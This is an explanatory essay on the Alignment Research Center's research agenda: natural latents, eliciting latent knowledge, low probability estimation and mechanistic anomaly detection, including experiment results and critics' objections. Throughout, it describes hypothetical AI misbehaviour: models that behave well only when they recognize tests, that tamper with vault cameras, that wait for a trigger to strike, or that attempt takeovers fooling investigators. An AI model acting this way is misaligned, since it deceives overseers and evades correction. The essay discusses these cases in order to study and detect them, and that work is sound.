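Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of the hypothesis precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias accounts for everything the batches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. One can also estimate the bias from either batch alone, usually to within about 0.03. They call this *redundancy*. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and the bias does so approximately.

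A variable can satisfy one condition without the other. The median of a batch of flips records whether most of them came up heads. Both batches will nearly always have the same median, so it is redundant, but it doesn't mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900, and if the first has 520, the second will probably have about 520. The median is the same in both cases, so knowing it doesn't account for this connection between the batches.

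Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable, so the bias must determine the median, at least approximately. If every bias was equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

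The translation theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things. Each agent has a latent variable that mediates between those two things. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers is a natural latent.

Bob could use the first batch of flips as his latent, because once he knows that batch, he learns nothing more about the second by looking at it again. He could also use the second batch. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be recoverable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

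If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this is the kind of worst-case guarantee ARC wants, because it covers every latent that fully explains how the two observations are related. But its conditions are demanding, and a natural latent doesn't always exist. For example, suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they match 90% of the time. Only a constant can be recovered with certainty from each bit alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits usually match. So there is no exact natural latent, and for any concept Alice might use, some possible Bob has a latent that doesn't determine that concept. A real AI might not resemble that Bob, but the breaker in ARC's method can choose him.

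The SmartVault poses a problem even when a natural latent exists. Suppose the two observable things are the feeds from two cameras. Normally, either feed is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. Once a thief has doctored both, anyone looking at either feed can tell only that a diamond *appears* to be there, which is the human simulator's answer. The diamond's actual position might be a natural latent over other parts of the world, such as different regions of the vault, but the theorem would then require the person and the predictor to make the same predictions about those parts. Their predictions differ when the predictor foresees a theft that no person would suspect.

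The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't establish how large the translation is, how long it takes to compute, or whether training would find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

Wentworth's earlier mathematics had drawn sharp criticism. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he shared the underlying hope, which he had come to independently, but that the theorem he examined most closely worked only for infinitely many variables. It therefore didn't apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Soares didn't doubt that the theorem was true, and he thought something like it could probably be repaired. He considered a critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, published shortly before his own, more thorough and more precise about the mathematical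 problems.

The 2025 theorem answers the complaint about infinity, since it works for two variables and tolerates approximation. But Soares also couldn't see how the mathematics led from gases to things like trees and windows, and that is still mostly unsettled. Wentworth calls natural latents a "foothold" and says the next one is "wide open". In particular, he doesn't yet know how a neural network represents the structure it finds in the world, which someone building a reporter would need to know. Some readers of his 2025 update were harsher. One thought the theory lumped together very different kinds of concept, and expected "love" and "humor" to depend on how human minds in particular are built.

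### Evidence from today's networks, and a fake tree

The evidence that concepts converge is encouraging but indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks and can successfully merge different networks. They also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations. However, merging usually combines models that began as copies of the same one, so its success is weak evidence that separately trained models converge. Language models also learn from human writing, so it is unsurprising that they pick up human concepts. None of this evidence comes from a model that understands the world much better than people do.

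Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, expects the resemblance between models' concepts and ours to weaken as models become more capable, especially once they surpass people. He also explains why finding a human concept in a model might not help. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A model that predicts people benefits from learning this procedure, including its faults, because the procedure determines how they react to the fake. It benefits much less from learning what is really a tree, meaning what people would conclude after studying as much biology as they liked. Someone who searched the model for "tree" could easily find the first concept and mistake it for the second.

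Gao hopes that the real concept will turn out to be useful for the model's own predictions, or at least easy to derive from the concepts the model does use. Good enough training might then favor the real concept because it would take less computation. He says that a sizable part of his remaining optimism rests on this hope.

A commenter suggested that models trained on live human feedback would have to learn how human words correspond to the real world. Gao replied that the feedback comes from the same fallible procedure. If a model cuts down a tree and leaves a papier-mâché copy that fools the person giving feedback, the person will report that the tree is still there. One of ARC's two reporters would say that the tree is gone, while the other would agree with the person. They would differ even if the model had a good concept of a tree.

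## Whether the theory can reach real models

ARC's methods would eventually have to explain networks that have learned from the internet, talk to people and use outside tools. David Matolcsi doubted that they ever could when he left ARC in January 2025. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He says he never fully grasped how Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of the plan, expected it to work, so some of his objections may have answers he missed.

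### "Barack", then "Obama"

GPT-2, an early language model, outputs "Obama" after "Barack" because it has learned only that one name usually follows the other. The 2008 election could explain that pattern, and earlier events could explain the election, but none of that history is inside the network. Matolcsi calls such a pattern an *empirical regularity*, a fact about the data that a model has learned and that nothing inside the model explains further.

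So ARC can't demand an explanation for everything, but it also can't accept every reliable pattern as a regularity. If a model behaves well in every test, someone could call that a regularity too, and would then overlook a model that behaves well only because it recognizes the tests. Matolcsi says his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they could deal with empirical regularities. He came to think the project would most likely fail on that problem.

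ARC's plan at the time avoided drawing a sharp line. A loss function would score explanations by how much important behavior they covered, and a search with limited compute would look for the best one. But suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better. If the loss function rewards such explanations, the search could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew, before it reached anything related to deception. If the loss function doesn't reward deeper causes, the search may not break "the model behaves well in tests" down into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests is a way to get it".

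One defender of ARC replied that gradient descent already solves the same problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorize and which it should derive from a theory, but training to lower the loss sorts them out. On this view, a search for explanations would only have to treat as basic whatever gradient descent treats as basic. The response was that the search is harder, because gradient descent can produce a good model of the world without ruling out scheming. The search must always explain scheming, even where doing so neither improves predictions nor simplifies anything, without spending effort on other things that are equally irrelevant to performance.

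ARC also considered working backward from harm. Suppose a trusted model can reliably recognize catastrophic actions but is too slow to check every action. People could treat this slow model and the fast model they want to use as a single network, then explain why the network almost never outputs "catastrophic". They wouldn't need to explain parts of the fast model that don't affect that output. Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for tracing the "catastrophic" output back through the slow model to the relevant parts of the fast one.

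Some explanations depend on goals. Matolcsi expects food in the shop each morning because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. He doesn't know where they buy it, and in a world full of agents there is often no other short explanation. But "the vault's AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. Matolcsi never learned how far ARC would allow explanations of this kind.

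He gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success and said that his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He based his number on his own reading of the arguments and did not adjust it for the chance that he was wrong. He said that, given the stakes, any such adjustment would have obliged him to keep working at ARC. He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another laid road in New York. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique by accident.

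### Explaining the computation, learning the data

An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the agenda didn't depend on low probability estimation or mechanistic anomaly detection. The researcher argued that a formal theory of heuristic explanations that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that any theory covering a wide range of networks would still run into empirical regularities. After talking it over with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid them, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data.

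Another commenter suggested having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the question purely mathematical. But the second network would also have learned from real data, so someone would have to explain the regularities inside it.

A bolder reply came in 2026 from an author newly "back at ARC", almost certainly Christiano. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as empirical regularities. Christiano agrees that this was alarming, since it left no clear reason to treat "the model tells the truth" differently. ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes and to reserve that treatment for data from an unknown source.

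He also thinks ARC no longer has to ration effort inside the network. He describes a family of estimators *G*ₘ(*X* | π), where *X* is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and *m* is the amount of computation. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about a trillion parameters that helps to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to specify might need another *n* bits of advice. The explanation records the structure that the network learned, and the computation measured by *m* handles the many unstructured details.

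Ordinary machine learning would supply facts about the data, with a preference for simple ones such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt it. ARC would have to derive the nice behavior from simpler facts and the network's mechanisms.

This addresses the worry that ARC could excuse any failure by calling it a regularity. If ARC can't explain a network that works entirely inside a well-defined computer environment, it can't use that excuse. Apples and the Moon are a harder case because they involve facts about the data, and Christiano concedes that ARC must still choose which of those facts to model. He wants roughly the ones that the AI learned, but he also wants simple ones, and gravity may be simpler than a long list of things that fall. He is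 optimistic about resolving this, though it isn't ARC's main focus, and he acknowledges that the changes move much of the difficulty to earlier steps.

He makes no promise about what happens when an AI builds another AI. He says that neither people nor the first AI can be sure the new one is aligned, and that ARC would help the first AI with alignment just as it tries to help human researchers.

ARC has also postponed the problem of referring to the diamond itself. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is starting with computations, where every term has an exact meaning, and will then move on to things people can observe. After that, it would need to refer to whatever *causes* the observations, such as an actual diamond, and he calls his ideas about this "far from a complete story". Until then, people could use an estimator to estimate the probability that an incident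 would look horribly wrong if they investigated it. He expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would fool the investigators too.

Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, describes how the theory might use real data. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. He thinks it is safe to learn such facts from samples because, unless someone poisons the data, nothing has shaped them to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model's parameters to do so.

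Samples can then give a more accurate estimate than a plain average does. Suppose the inputs *x* follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1, and the goal is to estimate the average of *x*². Averaging *x*² over *T* samples gives an expected squared error of 6/*T*. Using the samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average of *x*² from the bell curve, gives about 4/*T*. The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve with that variance.

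A wrong assumption can do far more harm than this does good. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines an AI that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. If each property turns up twice in 10,000 samples and the three are independent, the combination has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 25 million times as likely.

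ARC's position was that it needs to know only as much about such correlations as the model does. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he doubts that a model usually knows how often an odd mix of inputs will make it fail, so ARC couldn't predict ordinary accidents well. A scheming model might have its own estimate of how likely it is to see its signal to strike. Extracting that estimate would be useful, but he points out that this is more or less the ELK problem again. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now sees a series of bounded technical questions where he used to see no way to approach the problem.

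### Rare outputs and random networks

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested low probability estimation (LPE) on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton picked tokens whose probabilities, measured over about 4 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

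The method closest to ARC's ideas splits each sampled set of activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs, into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples can in principle yield about 4 billion combinations. The main alternative was importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the token, samples those more often, and corrects for the oversampling. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling generally did better, and Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the activation method because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior, which a scheming model might make nearly impossible.

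*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes Wu and Hilton's 2024 comparison look less decisive. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the token, so it estimates the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

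Parulekar and Liu also introduce a method that reaches a rare event through a series of thresholds. Nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the one before, have a combined probability of one in a billion. When the scoring treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beats the strongest older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more heavily, ARC's old method can do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method is progress on LPE, but not quite on ARC's version of it, because ARC wants a mechanistic estimator that avoids trusting patterns in samples. The new method fits a distribution to activations and searches within that, so it could miss whatever the fitted distribution leaves out.

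ARC's best result is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without using samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies it to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which each unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm starts from a known bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of activations layer by layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second describe how the activations vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

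For a network of fixed depth with *n* units per layer, and for small enough errors, ARC proves that a version of the algorithm needs time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling about 1,000-fold in networks with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The algorithm also estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples.

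Depth is one limitation. ARC conjectures that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the network's width, and *K* is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. When *K* is 4, going from two layers to eight would raise this bound 256-fold. Widening the network would lower it, but nobody knows whether an algorithm of this kind can match sampling as networks get deeper.

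A larger limitation is that the result shows deduction can beat sampling on random networks, which have no learned structure, whereas ARC's plan depends on finding such structure in trained networks. When ARC used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate a random one, the algorithm worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer apply once training begins. Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks. Matolcsi had said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if one method explained several networks doing different tasks of this sort.

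### Telling Alice from Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested MAD more directly on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, though not in the form ARC has in mind. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned the models' normal internal activity from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions with unfamiliar names.

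Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, averaged over many detectors. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama's scores were also near chance on three other non-arithmetic tasks, but Llama had never learned to treat Bob differently on those tasks, so there was no anomaly to find. The population task is a doubtful test too, because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and for none of the hard ones. The clearest failure is on the sentiment task, where even the best detectors reached only about 0.75.

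The successes are also hard to interpret. On Llama, one detector scored 0.76 where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.77 where they would differ. MAD needs detectors that work even when the answers agree, since a doctored camera and an honest one can show the same picture. But a detector that responded only to the names would do equally well in both cases. Johnston and colleagues added extra names to make this harder, and scores on most tasks fell. On modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, detectors scored 0.88 on Mistral although the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so whatever they detected had little effect on its answers.

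Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful when the stakes are low. These detectors flag statistical outliers without explaining anything, so their failures don't refute ARC's version of MAD, which doesn't yet exist in a form anyone could test. Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

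### Today's systems and later ones

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought interpretability researchers were wrong to largely give up on complete explanations. Christiano also likes ambitious interpretability, but he thinks both it and ARC's agenda are extremely hard, and he understands why others choose more practical work.

ARC avoids one difficulty because its explanations don't have to make sense to people. But it has no partial version of its method for today's large models.

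Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, pressed Christiano on why a tool good enough for superintelligence wouldn't help with the systems people have now. Christiano's comments in 2026 suggest why the benefits might come late. ARC wants an exhaustive explanation that captures all the structure a network has learned, and is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. A method like this might do nothing useful for large models until most of it worked. This answer is coherent, but it means ARC can't cite gradual improvements on real systems as evidence of progress and has to rely on small networks instead.

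Nate Soares of MIRI raised the opposite concern, about systems more advanced than today's. He argued that a reporter will fail when a model's capabilities come from somewhere other than gradient descent. For example, a system might work out new ideas while it runs, much as people learn physics rather than inherit it through evolution. A reporter trained on the system's earlier concepts might not be able to read the new ones. Christiano replied that this restates ELK, since a reporter that misses what the model has worked out isn't reporting what the model knows. Each found the other's account too vague.

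Christiano is right that a worst-case solution would have to cover such a system. But Soares's objection also applies to ARC's newer plan, which relies on recording structure as training adds it to the weights. If a system keeps learning after training, the record will be out of date unless ARC keeps adding to it or can predict from the weights what the system will later discover.
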